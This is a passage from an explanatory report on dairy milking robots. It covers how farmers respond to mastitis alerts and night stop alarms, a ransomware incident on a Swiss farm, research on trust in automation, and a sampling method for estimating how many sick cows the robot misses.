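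The evidence that a quick response is worthwhile is stronger for cows that have recently calved. Dairy Herd Management's *The Cost of Missing Sick Fresh Cows* reports on research at Cornell University that compared a health programme based on sensor alerts with one based only on looking at the cows. With the alerts, staff found more disease and treated more cows, fewer cows had left the herd by 100 days after calving, and cash flow improved despite the extra costs. The research covered several diseases, so it doesn't show what happens to a cow with mild mastitis in the middle of her lactation.

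According to Melkvee's *Mastitis monitoring melkrobot faalt*, Hogeveen advised farmers to be more attentive and said sensors should be more accurate and report only severe mastitis. An alert list limited to severe cases would leave the farmer much less triage to do, if the software could recognise those cases.

### Waiting for the fourth warning

In the summer of 2021, Bausewein and colleagues sent an online survey to 108 farmers who had taken part in their Bavarian field test, and 47 completed it. Of these, 68% looked at the alert list twice a day and 27% once a day or less. The median farmer spent five minutes a day on the list and another ten in the barn checking the herd's udders. Ten minutes might be enough to find and examine two or three cows.

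About 53% of the farmers said they often checked a newly flagged cow within 12 hours, although the paper's abstract gives 23%. Another 42% checked only after four or more warnings in a row. At two and a half milkings a day, the fourth warning comes more than a day after the first. The German ministry advises examining every flagged cow immediately. And 57% agreed that they no longer checked "chronic" cows, which trigger alerts repeatedly without visible signs of mastitis.

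Waiting for more warnings filters out accidental readings, much as the software does when it requires two high readings in a row. This is reasonable for mild mastitis, but a severely ill cow may stop coming to the robot and so never trigger a fourth warning. Farmers who wait need to go and see any cow who is overdue for milking.

In their field test report, Bausewein and colleagues expected false alerts to reduce farmers' confidence in the system. Nearly half of the farmers surveyed complained of too many false alerts, but 68% were very satisfied with how well the robot detected clinical mastitis. The researchers found no link between complaining about false alerts and how often or how long a farmer inspected the cows. If false alerts wore farmers out, one might expect those who complained to inspect their cows less. But 47 answers are too few to detect a modest difference, and the farmers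 were describing their own diligence. They were also volunteers whose herds had healthier udders than the Bavarian average.

### Responses over a year

A better way to test for fatigue is to follow the same farmers over time. If the alerts stay equally reliable, fatigued farmers should respond to them less and less, while farmers who are triaging should keep responding about as often. Eckelkamp and Bewley followed four farms in Kentucky for a year in *On-farm use of disease alerts generated by precision dairy technology* (2020). The alerts came from wearable sensors instead of milking robots. Each of 1,171 cows wore a leg tag and a neck collar, which measured her activity, lying time and eating time. A cow triggered an alert when at least one of these fell 30% or more below her average for the previous ten days. The farmers received a daily list of alerts and recorded whether they believed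 each one and whether they went to look at the cow.

The system raised 24,012 alerts, about 16 per farm per day. Farmers looked at the cow after 21% of them and doubted only 8%, so disbelief was not the main reason they left most cows unchecked. *Producer perception of precision dairy monitoring technology health alerts*, an earlier analysis of the same farms by Eckelkamp and Bewley, lists the reasons farmers gave. Sometimes the change seemed too small to worry about, or the farmer had no time. In other cases the weather had changed, or hoof trimming or a vet's visit had upset the cow's routine, so an alert could be true without giving the farmer anything to do.

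The farms received similar numbers of alerts, from about 5,600 to 6,700 each, but one farmer checked 2% of them and another 44%. The farms used the same sensors and alert rule, so most of that difference must come from the farms themselves, perhaps from how much time people had or which alerts they thought were worth checking.

As the year went on, the farmers became more likely to ignore alerts completely. This is the best evidence for fatigue in any of these studies, but there are other explanations. The farmers had to record a judgement on every alert for a year, and may have tired of the recording rather than the alerts. In the earlier analysis they left 37% of alerts unanswered, and they may have dealt with some of those cows without writing it down. They may also have learned which alerts rarely led to anything useful, in which case it was sensible to ignore them.

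The farmers were more likely to believe an alert and check the cow on days with 20 or fewer alerts, on weekdays, and when the cow had recently calved. They seem to have spent their limited time where it was most useful, and the Cornell research suggests they were right to favour recently calved cows.

De Jong, Hempenius and van der Kamp, of Lely's farm management staff, also responded to Buma's finding. In *How farmers make 'sense' from sensor data*, they measured the time between the first alert and the treatment for 79,230 mastitis treatments on 2,504 farms in seven countries. Farmers were quicker to treat cows in their first lactation than older cows, and slower to treat cows late in lactation. They were also quick to treat cows with a high expected yield and cows with a very low expected yield, which the analysts took to be severe cases. The analysts concluded that treatment was an economic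 decision.

Lely has an interest in showing that its alerts are useful, and the data include only cows that farmers eventually treated, so they can't show how many sick cows nobody examined. But farmers who had stopped paying attention to alerts probably wouldn't respond so differently to different cows. This kind of triage may also make an older cow near the end of her lactation wait longer with an udder that is just as painful.

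### When the list gets shorter

Cutting the number of false alerts would be another test, provided researchers count the checks farmers make as well as the share of alerts they check. If a manufacturer removed only the weakest alerts, farmers who had been practising triage would go on checking roughly the same cows, and the share would rise only because the list was shorter. Farmers who had been skipping alerts out of fatigue should start checking more cows than before.

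The closest thing to such a test is a student thesis, *A throughout evaluation of the Lely Astronaut automatic milking system's health report* (van de Wetering, 2019). Lely extended its udder health report to cover other diseases in 2016. The thesis describes three or four visits to each of six farms around Utrecht and examinations of the cows that triggered 41 alerts. About 90% of the alerts were correct, and farmers checked an average of 56%, far more than the 4% in Buma's study.

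The 41 alerts amount to about two per visit, compared with 12 per visit in Buma's study. The farmers checked roughly one cow per visit, up from one every two or three visits. The number of checks per visit rose much less than the share of alerts checked, but it still more than doubled, so the farmers in the earlier study may have had some alert fatigue. The comparison is weak because the farms were different and the later study counted an alert as correct if the cow had any illness. The shorter list also missed cows, since about one in nine of the unlisted cows that van de Wetering picked at random had a health problem.

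| Study | Setting | Alerts per farm per day | Share of alerts that were real | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mastitis detection on farms with an AMS* | Seven Dutch farms | 12 | 40% (any mastitis) | 4% |
| *On-farm use of disease alerts generated by precision dairy technology* | Four Kentucky farms | 16 | Unknown | 21% |
| van de Wetering | Six Dutch farms | About 2 | 90% (any illness) | 56% |

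A shortage of labor may matter as much as the share of false alerts. Farmers in both Buma's study and the Kentucky study gave lack of time as a reason for not checking cows, and in the Bavarian survey 80% of farmers went through the list almost entirely on their own.

Triage under time pressure explains more of this evidence than fatigue does, though the evidence from Kentucky gives some reason to suspect both. To separate them, researchers could hide the weakest alerts from a randomly chosen half of a group of farms for several months. They could then examine every flagged cow on all the farms, including cows whose alerts were hidden, and record how ill each one was. This would also show what happens to the cows that farmers leave for later.

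### Treating cows that only seem ill

Farmers can also respond too strongly to an alert. *Performance of a Sensor-Based Health Monitoring System* (Pries, Nankemann and colleagues, 2026) followed 102 mastitis alerts in 2025 on nine German farms, eight of which milked conventionally. A sensor in the cow's stomach measured her temperature and movement, and AI software interpreted the readings. Alerts were rare, between 3 and 23 per farm in the study, and seven of the farms used them as their main way of finding mastitis.

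Farm staff examined each flagged cow and took milk samples, and the researchers asked again four days later whether she had developed clinical mastitis. Of the 102 flagged cows, 40 (39%) had it. The farms also treated 39 of the other 62, mostly with anti-inflammatory painkillers alone, though seven received antibiotics. German guidelines allow treatment of subclinical mastitis during lactation only in special cases, after a laboratory has identified the bacteria.

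Some of those 39 treatments may have prevented an illness that was about to appear, so the researchers can't be sure that all of them were unnecessary. They advise farmers never to treat a cow because of an alert alone. But a farmer who examines a cow once, finds nothing and dismisses the alert as false can miss a real case. In 19 of the 40 clinical cases, the staff diagnosed mastitis only in the four days after the day they took the samples.

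## Being on call for a machine that never stops

Farmers can decide when to read the alert list and which cows to check. With a stop alarm they have neither choice, because the robot has already stopped and the cows keep coming. Someone therefore has to stay within reach of a phone, and usually of the barn, at all hours.

### Why a stopped robot can't wait

The frequency of a robot's stop alarms depends on the cows and on the condition and cleanliness of the equipment, according to NSW DPI. Operators at two Swedish dairy farms, interviewed for *Farm operators' experiences of advanced technology and automation in Swedish agriculture*, said the system sends serious faults to a mobile phone and puts the rest on a list for later. The call goes to one assigned phone, according to *Occupational Health and Safety of Finnish Dairy Farmers Using Automatic Milking Systems* (Karttunen, Rautiainen and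 Lunner-Kolstrup, 2016), so whoever carries it is on call.

A robot milks one cow at a time and has little time to spare. Under NSW DPI's targets, it spends more than 85% of the day milking or cleaning and is free for less than 10%, or under two and a half hours. At six to eight milkings an hour, it misses about 20 milkings in a three-hour stop, and making up for them would take all its free time for more than a day. If it stopped at eleven at night and the farmer slept through the alarm until six in the morning, the herd would miss 42 to 56 milkings, roughly 30% of the daily total.

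In practice, many of those milkings would never happen, and the cows would go longer between visits. Lundström and Lindblom (2021) warn in *Care in dairy farming with automatic milking systems* that irregular milking can reduce a cow's yield and eventually harm her health. The same fault is less disruptive in a parlour for a herd of similar size, because the parlour stands empty for most of the day and a three-hour repair delays only one milking.

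A second robot could take some of the waiting cows, but it would normally be almost as busy as the first. Many farms have only one robot. Of the 228 Finnish farms that Karttunen and colleagues surveyed, 155 had a single milking stall. In Lundström and Lindblom's survey, 45% of the Swedish farms had a single robot.

### Most failures call nobody

Lely's *Decision support*, a guide to its herd software, reports an average of 4.9 failed (incomplete) milkings per robot per day across 14,000 robots. The best tenth had 1.7. The average comes to 34 a week, compared with NSW DPI's target of fewer than two stop alarms a week. At those rates, more than nine failures in ten would pass without a call, even if every stop alarm began with a failed milking. The comparison is rough because the average is worldwide, the target is Australian, and Lely does not specify which failures trigger a call.

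A failed milking still makes work. Someone may have to fetch the cow and bring her back, and her extra visits use up the robot's free time. Lely's software flags cows that do not seem ill but have had more than four failures in a week, and suggests a remedy for the cause. If a cow's teats are too close together, it suggests milking her less often, because a fuller udder spreads them apart. If the cups attach but no milk comes, the farmer should watch a milking and check for mastitis or a damaged teat. A cow near the end of her pregnancy may be ready for drying off. The farmer can do all of this at a convenient time during the day.

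### Who feels more stress, and about what

In 2014 the importers of Finland's three robot brands emailed a survey to every robot farm in the country. Karttunen and colleagues analysed the answers of 228 farmers who had also milked conventionally, a response rate of 25%. With the robot, 48% felt less mental stress than with conventional milking, 32% felt more and 20% noticed no difference. Almost all (98%) reported less physical strain. The farms were typical in their number of milking stalls, but farmers with strong feelings about their robots, good or bad, may have been more likely to answer.

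Lundström and Lindblom interviewed nine farmers, four advisers and two company representatives, and used the interviews to write a questionnaire. DeLaval and Lely circulated it in their newsletters, and the researchers posted it in a Facebook group for robot farmers. Of the 188 owners whose answers they analysed, 154 had experience of both ways of milking. About a third of those 154 reported more mental stress, a third reported less, and a third reported no change. Nobody knows how many farmers saw the invitation, so there is no response rate, and the researchers do not claim that the results represent all Swedish robot farms. Still, both surveys suggest that stress rises for about one farmer in three.

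Both also asked what caused the stress. The table gives the share of farmers who felt at least some.

| Cause of stress | Finland (228 farmers) | Sweden (188 owners) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms at night | 71.5% | 50% |
| Alarms during waking hours | 27% | – |
| Constant standby or responsibility | 52% | About half |
| Trusting relief workers or hired staff with the robot | 68% | – |
| The robot's reliability | 33% | 36% |
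| The risk of downtime | – | 68% |
| Maintenance and service | 41% | 34% |

The Finnish farmers were twice as likely to worry about leaving the robot to a relief worker as about the robot's reliability. In Sweden, almost twice as many owners worried about downtime as about reliability. Downtime can worry owners more because even a reliable robot can cause a great deal of trouble on the rare night when it stops.

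### The alarms and the waiting

Most of the Finnish farmers who found night alarms stressful rarely had one. About 87% of farmers had few or none in a month, 12% had them at least weekly and 1% had them almost every night. Even if every farmer with weekly or more frequent alarms was among the 71.5% who found them stressful, at least two thirds of those with few or none must have found them stressful too.

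This suggests that being on call burdens farmers in two ways. Alarms are a burden that grows with their number and with how many come at night. Having to stay reachable is also a burden, even on quiet nights. A Swedish farmer complained to Lundström and Lindblom of not even being able to go to the cinema, because the phone might have been ringing for an hour by the time it was switched back on.

The evidence for the second burden is suggestive but not conclusive. Karttunen and colleagues put "none" and "few" in the same category, and one bad night a month may be enough to make a farmer call night alarms stressful. Fewer farmers were stressed by the round-the-clock standby (52%) than by night alarms, and only 10% found it very stressful, compared with 20% for the alarms. If the whole problem were having to be reachable, at least as many farmers should have found standby stressful. Being woken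 is probably the worst part, even when it seldom happens, and constant standby is a milder burden.

Just under 3% of the Finnish farmers were considering a return to parlour milking, and one reason they gave was that constant standby was too much for a person working alone.

### Does a robot cost the farmer sleep?

A milking robot may wake the farmer at night, but it also spares them from getting up early to milk. Mickey Aylard, a Canadian farmer interviewed in FOX 5 NY's *Robots milk cows so farmers can sleep later*, used to get up at three in the morning to milk a hundred cows and now starts at half past five or six. She says the extra sleep has made a huge difference to her family's mental health. The story also describes University of Guelph research in which farmers with robots reported better mental health than their peers, and farmers who worked alone reported more stress. Trevor DeVries,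 one of the researchers, cautioned that his team had not measured changes over time and so could not tell what caused what.

At least 74% of the Finnish farmers said the robot had given them more leisure and a better quality of life, but their answers about getting enough sleep were mixed. Van Dooren, Oude Vrielink and colleagues report in *Does automatic milking influence farmers health and wellbeing?* that 86% of farmers with robots in an earlier European survey spent more time with their families.

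Van Dooren and his colleagues ran their own study between 2003 and 2006, with 60 Dutch farmers in four equal groups. One group had used robots for more than two years, and another had tried them and gone back to conventional milking. The third group was about to install a robot and the fourth a new parlour, and both filled in the questionnaires before and after the change. The sleep scores below are on a scale from 0 to 30, where a low score means few problems.

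| Group | Before | At least six months after |
|---|---|---|
| New robot | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| New parlour | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| More than two years with a robot | – | 3.5 |

The experienced robot users slept best, and the researchers concluded that farmers sleep worse for a while after getting any new milking equipment. Another possible explanation is that farmers who slept badly with a robot got rid of it, which would have put them in the group that went back. The table of results does not include that group's sleep scores.

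van Dooren and colleagues also concluded that robots hinder farmers' social life. Farmers with new robots did score worse on this than farmers with new parlours, 17.6 against 12.0. But they had scored 19.3 before the robot arrived, so the difference was already there, and if anything it shrank slightly. Perhaps farmers with little time for friends are more likely to buy a robot.

The link with experience was reversed in Finland, where 71% of farmers who had installed their robot that year reported less mental stress, compared with 46% of those who had owned one for longer. The newcomers may have had better robots, or they may still have been enjoying the end of early milking. Neither study followed farmers for long enough to show whether experience itself affects stress.

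All of these results depend on farmers' own reports. Eastwood, Edwards and colleagues (2025) write in *Quantitative methodologies to assess sleep, wellbeing and physical health* that the same is true of most research on farmers' sleep. They gave nine New Zealand farmers a ring that records sleep and followed them for 119 days during and after the calving season. Those who milked twice a day slept less than those who milked three times every two days. Hall, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *An exploration into the sleep of workers on block-calving, pasture-based dairy farms*, studied the sleep of 33 workers on ten farms. These studies show that people on working farms can be monitored for months and that the milking schedule may affect how much they sleep, though neither study was about robots.

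Researchers could use the same rings to separate the two burdens on a robot farm, because the robot logs the time of each alarm. They could compare nights with an alarm, nights when the farmer had the phone but it stayed silent, and nights when somebody else had it. If farmers slept worse on silent nights with the phone than on nights without it, being on standby would itself be making their sleep worse.

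### Fewer alarms

The easiest remedy is to stop minor faults from triggering phone calls at night. One owner in *Farm operators' experiences of advanced technology and automation in Swedish agriculture* accepted only stop alarms after dark, and a farmer interviewed by Lundström and Lindblom had switched off many alarms and managed without them. This can greatly reduce the number of calls on a farm that has never changed its settings, but it doesn't reduce the most important alarms. A farmer who switches off too many alarms won't discover a fault until morning, when cows are already waiting to be milked.

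The robot also recovers from many small faults without help, most obviously by trying again to attach a cup, though retrying can't fix a broken part. Each retry also takes time. Lely recommends keeping connection attempts under 1.3, presumably per teat, while the Polish robot described earlier averaged 1.44. A robot that constantly retries may never call the farmer, but it has less free time to catch up after a real stop.

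Regular washing and servicing prevent some stops. Lely's checklist includes cleaning the laser and camera, calibrating the arm and keeping the software up to date. The Swedish dairy farms also kept a large stock of spare parts so that repairs wouldn't have to wait for deliveries. But some faults need the supplier's mechanic, and 41% of the Finnish farmers felt stress about depending on the mechanics' skill and punctuality. One of the Swedish farmers kept only 50 cows per robot, partly to give the robots "a bit of free time". That makes a stop less urgent but requires more robots for the same number of cows.

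Farmers can fix many problems over the internet without going to the barn. One Swedish couple did this while on holiday in the United States, where the time difference meant that the night alarms came in the evening. They still needed someone at home for problems that had to be fixed by hand. Remote repair shortens the interruption, but a farmer at home still has to wake up to answer a night alarm.

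### Somebody else to answer

A farmer can stop being reachable only when someone else takes over the phone. The interview study at the two Swedish dairy farms proposes that neighbouring farms take turns on standby from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., or that large farms staff the barn around the clock. It does not report a trial of either idea.

Suppose five farms with one robot each share a night rota, and each robot raises two stop alarms a week, spread evenly over day and night. Each robot then raises about three alarms a month between ten at night and six in the morning. Each farmer is on call for all five robots one night in five, and so still gets about three night alarms a month but has the other four nights free. Better maintenance that halved the number of alarms would halve how often each farmer is woken, but without a rota each would still have to be reachable every night.

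A neighbour on the rota would also have to drive to the farm in the dark and know its robot and its cows. Employees are closer, and 83% of the Swedish farms had at least one, but owners found it hard to pass the alarms on to people employed to work during the day. Among the Finns, 36% felt stress about trusting family members to manage the robot, and 68% about trusting relief workers or hired staff. Many farmers therefore worry about handing over the robot, even though doing so would relieve them of constant standby.

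Farmers in Finland have unusually good conditions for handing their work over to someone else. In 2016, livestock farmers there were entitled to 26 days of holiday with a free relief worker to look after the animals, and 95% of the farmers surveyed used one. Karttunen and colleagues report that 81% gave outside workers both spoken training and comprehensive written instructions. At least half of those who worried about their relief workers must therefore have already provided instructions. Instructions surely help with the faults someone foresaw, but a relief worker alone with a stopped robot may face an unforeseen one. Karttunen and colleagues recommend proper courses in daily robot management for everyone who works with the robots.

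### When the power, the phone or the computer fails

Some of the Finnish farmers said power failures were also stressful. A power cut stops every robot at once, so a second robot is no help, and nobody can restore the power remotely. If the farm's router also loses power, the farmer may not be able to see from home what has happened.

An alarm also depends on a working phone and network. If the battery is flat or the signal is gone, the farmer will hear nothing and assume that the robot is milking. A second phone number protects against a flat battery. To protect against a lost signal, the system needs to send a warning when a connection drops, and at least some systems do.

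In 2023, Vital Bircher, a farmer in the Swiss canton of Zug, received a text message warning him that his milking robot had lost its connection to the computer. He thought little of it at first, because the robot still recognised the cows and went on milking them. *Nur das Nötigste auf Stall-PC* (Bühlmann and Haldimann, 2024), an article in the farming newspaper Schweizer Bauer, reported that criminals had encrypted his herd's data and wanted 10,000 francs to release it, which he refused to pay.

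*Milk Cow dies in Data Hostage Case*, an article from North Carolina State University's extension service, dates the attack to November 2023 and reports that the ransomware locked the computer and its records. It corrects accounts in which hackers took over the robot itself. Bircher recovered the older records through an earlier version of the software, but not the latest insemination dates, which farmers use to work out when each cow should calve. A vet later found that one cow's calf had died before birth. The vet could not save the cow and put her down. Bircher put his losses at about 6,000 francs, including the vet's bill and a new computer.

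The link between the attack and the cow's death rests on press reports and the farmer's account. The calf might have died anyway, although Bircher could have called the vet sooner if the due date had been available. The manufacturers regard the attack as an isolated case. It is worth knowing about because the robot kept milking throughout, so a farmer who relies on stop alarms to learn of serious trouble would have noticed nothing wrong while the records needed to care for the herd were gone.

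Marcel Schwager, head of sales at Lely Switzerland, told Bühlmann and Haldimann that farmers should use the barn computer only for essential work and copy its data every day to a memory stick stored elsewhere. A farmer who does this loses a day's records at most. Bircher now copies his to an external disk once a week and then unplugs it, so he could still lose a week's. NC State Extension also advises farmers to test whether they can restore their data from the copy, keep the supplier's contact details offline and write a plan for working without the computer. For a dairy farm, that plan could start with a printed list of cows that are due to calve or on antibiotics.

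## Checking how far the machine can be trusted

An alarm sounds when the robot cannot milk, but not when a sensor drifts or the software fails to flag a sick cow, so the farmer has to find out how far to rely on the robot for each of its tasks. Pilots, ships' crews and factory operators have the same problem, and most of the theory about it comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

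### Too much trust and too little

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for relying on automation too much, so that people monitor it poorly or accept its mistakes, and "disuse" for neglecting it where it would help. They blamed much disuse on false alarms, which often arise because whoever sets the alarm does not consider how rare the problem is. For example, most mastitis alerts are false even when the specificity is 99%.

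*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a faulty navigation system, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that depends on trust and on other things, such as workload. As the Kentucky study showed, a farmer who does not act on an alert does not necessarily distrust it.

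Well-calibrated trust rises and falls with what the machine can do. A farmer who trusts a robot with a specificity of 79% about as much as one with 92% is not distinguishing enough between them, because the first raises more than twice as many false alerts. Lee and See add that people should base their trust on each function rather than the whole machine, and adjust it as the machine's abilities change.

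People can base their trust on how a machine has performed, on how it works, or on what its designers built it for. Farmers can easily overlook the purpose of a mastitis alert. Bausewein and colleagues point out that these alerts seem to serve as early warnings, often of changes nobody can see. Farmers who check flagged cows only for clots in their milk will dismiss many correct alerts for subclinical mastitis, and trust the system less than they should.

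### Trusting the arm but not the index

In autumn 2021, Ekman and colleagues interviewed nine Swedish farmers with DeLaval robots. All of them left the milking to the robot arm, but they disagreed about which readings were useful. One farmer with 120 cows found DeLaval's mastitis index of little use and preferred conductivity, one of the index's inputs. A farmer with a cell counter called the robot's other functions a bit superfluous, while another complained that the counter often malfunctioned and needed a lot of maintenance.

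Farmers are sensible to judge each function separately, but they can still misjudge one. In the Bavarian survey, farmers rated how important each reading was in deciding whether to check a cow. On a scale from 1 to 7, cell counts averaged 6.3, blood and colour alerts 6.1, and conductivity 5.8. Yet Bausewein and colleagues cite research suggesting that a colour sensor alone is unsuitable for detecting clinical mastitis, because fat also affects the colour of milk. Farmers who rely on colour alone therefore probably trust it too much. Those who use it to confirm a conductivity alert may be right to value it, since alerts on the Dutch research farm were much more likely to be true when both sensors raised them.

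Distrust of one function can also spread to others. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight. Some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake, and the rest read about a flight without the fault. Those who read about the fault had less trust in both the masks and unrelated devices on the plane. Another 120 people reacted similarly to a rental car with a faulty fuel light.

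These people knew nothing else about the plane or the car, so they could reasonably take one fault as a sign of others. A farmer who has watched the arm attach thousands of cups has much better evidence about the arm. Distrust seems more likely to spread between functions whose results the farmer rarely sees. For example, a farmer tired of false mastitis alerts may start to ignore a more accurate alert for another disease.

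### What Swedish farmers expect to notice first

Before the interviews, Ekman and colleagues sent a survey to robot farms in Sweden's milk-recording scheme, which tests each cow's milk every month. They received 246 responses (35%). The survey described three cows with udder trouble. One had recently calved and had a fever, no appetite and a swollen udder. Another had a high cell count but normal-looking milk, and the third had abnormal milk and a sharp drop in yield. For each cow, the farmers chose which of seven things would probably alert them first, such as a mastitis warning, the monthly laboratory test or noticing her in the barn.

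The farmers' answers depended heavily on their equipment. The table compares groups by odds ratio, where the odds are the share of farmers who gave an answer divided by the share who did not.

| Expected first sign | Groups compared | Odds ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Mastitis warning from the robot | Lely users against DeLaval users | 6.5 (2.3–18.1) |
| Warning of abnormal milk | Farms with a cell counter against farms without | 6.5 (3.1–13.5) |
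| Monthly laboratory test | Farms with a cell counter against farms without | 0.41 (0.24–0.70) |

An odds ratio of 6.5 does not mean that 6.5 times as many farmers gave the answer. If 10% of DeLaval users had expected a mastitis warning to come first, about 42% of Lely users would have expected the same.

Better detection could explain part of the difference between the brands. In the Bavarian field test, Bausewein and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 78% for Lely and 61% for DeLaval, so the odds that the robot flagged a sick cow were a little more than twice as high with Lely. This ratio is just below the range for the survey result, so better detection probably does not explain the whole difference. Ekman and colleagues think the main reason is how each maker's software presents its information. That is plausible, but it means a farmer's trust in a warning may depend on how prominently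 it appears on the screen. Farmers may also have understood "mastitis warning" differently.

The interviews suggest that many farmers use a simpler method. They start the day with a list of cows that are late for milking, fetch them, and notice the sick ones on the way. This method does not depend on the milk sensors, so it can reveal a cow who is too ill to visit the robot. But a cow with mild mastitis may keep coming on time, and this method would miss her.

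The interviewed farmers mostly kept the factory settings, although some had adjusted the limit at which the robot diverts milk from the tank. One said the settings had been there from the beginning, and another had no time to explore the software because the cows needed looking after.

The survey records what farmers expected to notice rather than what they did when a cow fell ill. Many farmers ticked several answers instead of one. Ten of the 19 farmers invited to an interview declined, mainly for lack of time, so the busiest farmers may be missing from the interviews. One of the researchers worked for DeLaval and another partly for Växa, a Swedish advisory organisation for farmers. They state that this did not influence the results, and the main finding does not particularly favour DeLaval.

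### When a sensor replaces the laboratory

Farms with a cell counter were less likely to expect the monthly laboratory test to be the first sign of trouble. With an odds ratio of 0.41, if half the farms without a counter expected this, about 29% of farms with one would. Relying less on the monthly test makes sense for finding sick cows, because a sensor can measure a cow many times between tests, and a case may come and go before the next sample.

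But the laboratory test can also check the sensor. If a cell counter gradually begins to read low, its readings fall for every cow, so none stands out. The farmer may even conclude that udder health has improved. Comparing the sensor's counts with laboratory counts from the same milking would reveal the error. The badly calibrated sensors in the early Danish test showed that this is a realistic problem.

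One interviewed farmer said that leaving the milk-recording scheme could help pay for a cell counter but would feel a bit empty. Others thought the robot's data had made membership redundant. The share of Swedish cows in the scheme fell from about 85% in 2000 to 76% in 2021. Ekman and colleagues suggest that farmers' own sensors may have contributed, but they did not test this. Their survey went only to farms still in the scheme, so it missed anyone who had already given up the laboratory test for a sensor. The odds ratio may therefore understate how far sensors have displaced the test.

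Not all farmers are moving in this direction. Bovine Veterinarian's *Data Fatigue* reports that more American producers are relying on consultants and traditional milk recording instead of specialised on-farm software.

The dairy's test of the milk in the tank is also independent of the robot, but it is too coarse to reveal one missed cow. Suppose 99 cows average 150,000 cells per millilitre and one infected cow has 3 million. If all give the same amount of milk, the tank will contain 178,500 cells per millilitre, still below the 200,000 limit the interviewed farmers had to meet for full payment. To check the sensor, the laboratory has to test milk from individual cows, but not from the whole herd every month. A few dozen samples several times a year would probably reveal a large drift.

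### Waiting for an alarm before looking

A farmer can trust a milking robot's alerts without trusting that all is well when there is no alert. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) reports an experiment on these two kinds of trust with 60 students. The students searched blurred pictures for the digit 3 after seeing either a red cue, which meant the digit was there, or a green cue, which meant it was not. When a quarter of the red cues were wrong, the students showed no sign of relying on the green cues, even though 90% of the green cues were correct. But making the green cues less accurate did not change how the students responded to the red ones.

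If farmers behaved like these students, false alerts would make them inspect more unflagged cows. But the students learned after every picture whether they had been right, and half the pictures contained the digit. A farmer may never learn that the robot missed a mild case, and most inspections of unflagged cows find nothing. Inspecting a cow also takes much longer than checking a picture. Farmers who distrust the alerts may still rely on the robot to flag sick cows because they have no time to check the others.

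Brandon Treichler, a vet with an American milk producers' group, warns in *The robot uprising* (2019) that managing by data can encourage farmers and advisers to wait for alarms before looking for problems. He recommends watching whether cows kick at the cups and whether their teats are swollen or discoloured after milking, which can be signs that the machine is milking them badly. He photographs the teats with a phone on a selfie stick, because standing close to the cow and the robot's arm can be dangerous. According to Bausewein and colleagues, robots also do not detect injuries to the udder's skin or dermatitis in its cleft, so the absence of an alert does not rule out these problems.

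The farmer still needs to inspect some of the cows the milking system has passed as healthy, because a system that repeats the same measurement can also repeat the same mistake. Dairy Herd Management's *Why We Need Technology and Human Expertise* quotes the view that people need not check every cow because the system has already checked her two or three times that day. This is a fair argument against inspecting the whole herd at every milking.

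Robots do not necessarily make farmers passive. *The Social Robot* (Stræte, Vik and Hansen, 2017) reports interviews on 26 Norwegian robot farms. One farmer thought it quite profitable to spend a few minutes just watching the cows, and another knew the farm's 60 cows better than the 25 it had kept in the old barn. These farmers had also built or renovated their barns, so the robot was not the only change. About half the farms used only the most necessary data, and for some farmers the computer was a black box.

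### Measuring what the robot misses

Checking flagged cows shows how many alerts are correct, but not how many sick cows the robot misses. A farmer can find that out by inspecting cows the robot did not flag (unflagged checks). The following procedure would also work for functions other than mastitis detection.

1. Choose one function and decide what counts as a failure. For example, the robot fails if a cow has visibly abnormal milk and no alert in the previous 24 hours.
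2. Save the alert list, then draw cows at random from those not on it. Choosing the cows that are easiest to catch could bias the result.
3. Examine them without using the robot's readings. Hold each cow in a head lock, feel her udder and inspect the first milk from every teat, as the technicians in Bavaria did. To look for subclinical mastitis as well, test the cell count.
4. Record how many sick cows the robot missed. If there are too many, clean and test the sensors, then change one setting at a time.
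5. Start a new count after changing the settings, updating the software or replacing a sensor.

Cows that look ill or come late to milking still need attention, but the farmer should count them separately from the random sample. Including them would make the robot seem to miss more cases than it does.

Penn State Extension, an American university advisory service, warns that some alerts for cows around calving were designed on smaller European herds, so the factory settings may not suit a large American dairy. However, the Bavarian field test used the factory settings, so its results give a farmer who keeps them a rough idea of what to expect. A farmer who changes the settings can no longer rely on those results and has even more need to check cows the system has not flagged.

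### How many cows to check

Suppose a share *p* of the unflagged cows are sick. The chance that *n* independent checks find none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest share that is still compatible with finding nothing, at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

After 60 checks without a missed case, up to about 5% of unflagged cows could still be sick. After 300 such checks, still without a missed case, the limit is about 1%.

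The Bavarian results imply that the robots missed 69 clinical cases among roughly 6,000 unflagged cows, or just over 1%. If the robots had raised no alerts at all, 3.4% of the unflagged cows would have been sick, the same share as in the whole sample.

| Unflagged checks | Highest share of sick cows compatible with finding none | Chance of finding none with a typical Bavarian robot | Chance of finding none with a robot that never raises an alert |
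|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 50% | 13% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 31% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3% | Below 0.01% |

Sixty checks are a weak test, because a robot that never raised an alert would still pass about one time in eight. Three hundred checks would almost certainly expose such a robot, and would usually find a few cases that even a typical robot had missed.

A milking robot can miss most of the sick cows in a herd even when few of the cows it leaves unflagged are sick. Suppose it flags 12 cows in a herd of 100, and two of them have clinical mastitis. If 1% of the other 88 are also sick, the robot misses about 0.9 cases, and its sensitivity (the share of sick cows it flags) is 2 ÷ 2.9, or 69%. If 5% are sick, it misses 4.4 cases and its sensitivity is 31%. The farmer needs to examine both flagged and unflagged cows to estimate sensitivity.

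The examination can also miss cases. If it finds only 80% of them, the true share could be as high as about 1.25%, rather than 1%, even when 300 checks turn up no missed case. Checking ten cows a week, at a guessed five minutes each, would take less than an hour a week and reach 300 checks in 30 weeks. The farmer would still learn little about severe mastitis, which is too rare for random checks. It would be better to record every severe case, however someone found it, and look up whether the robot had raised an alert in time.

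### Why new cows count for more

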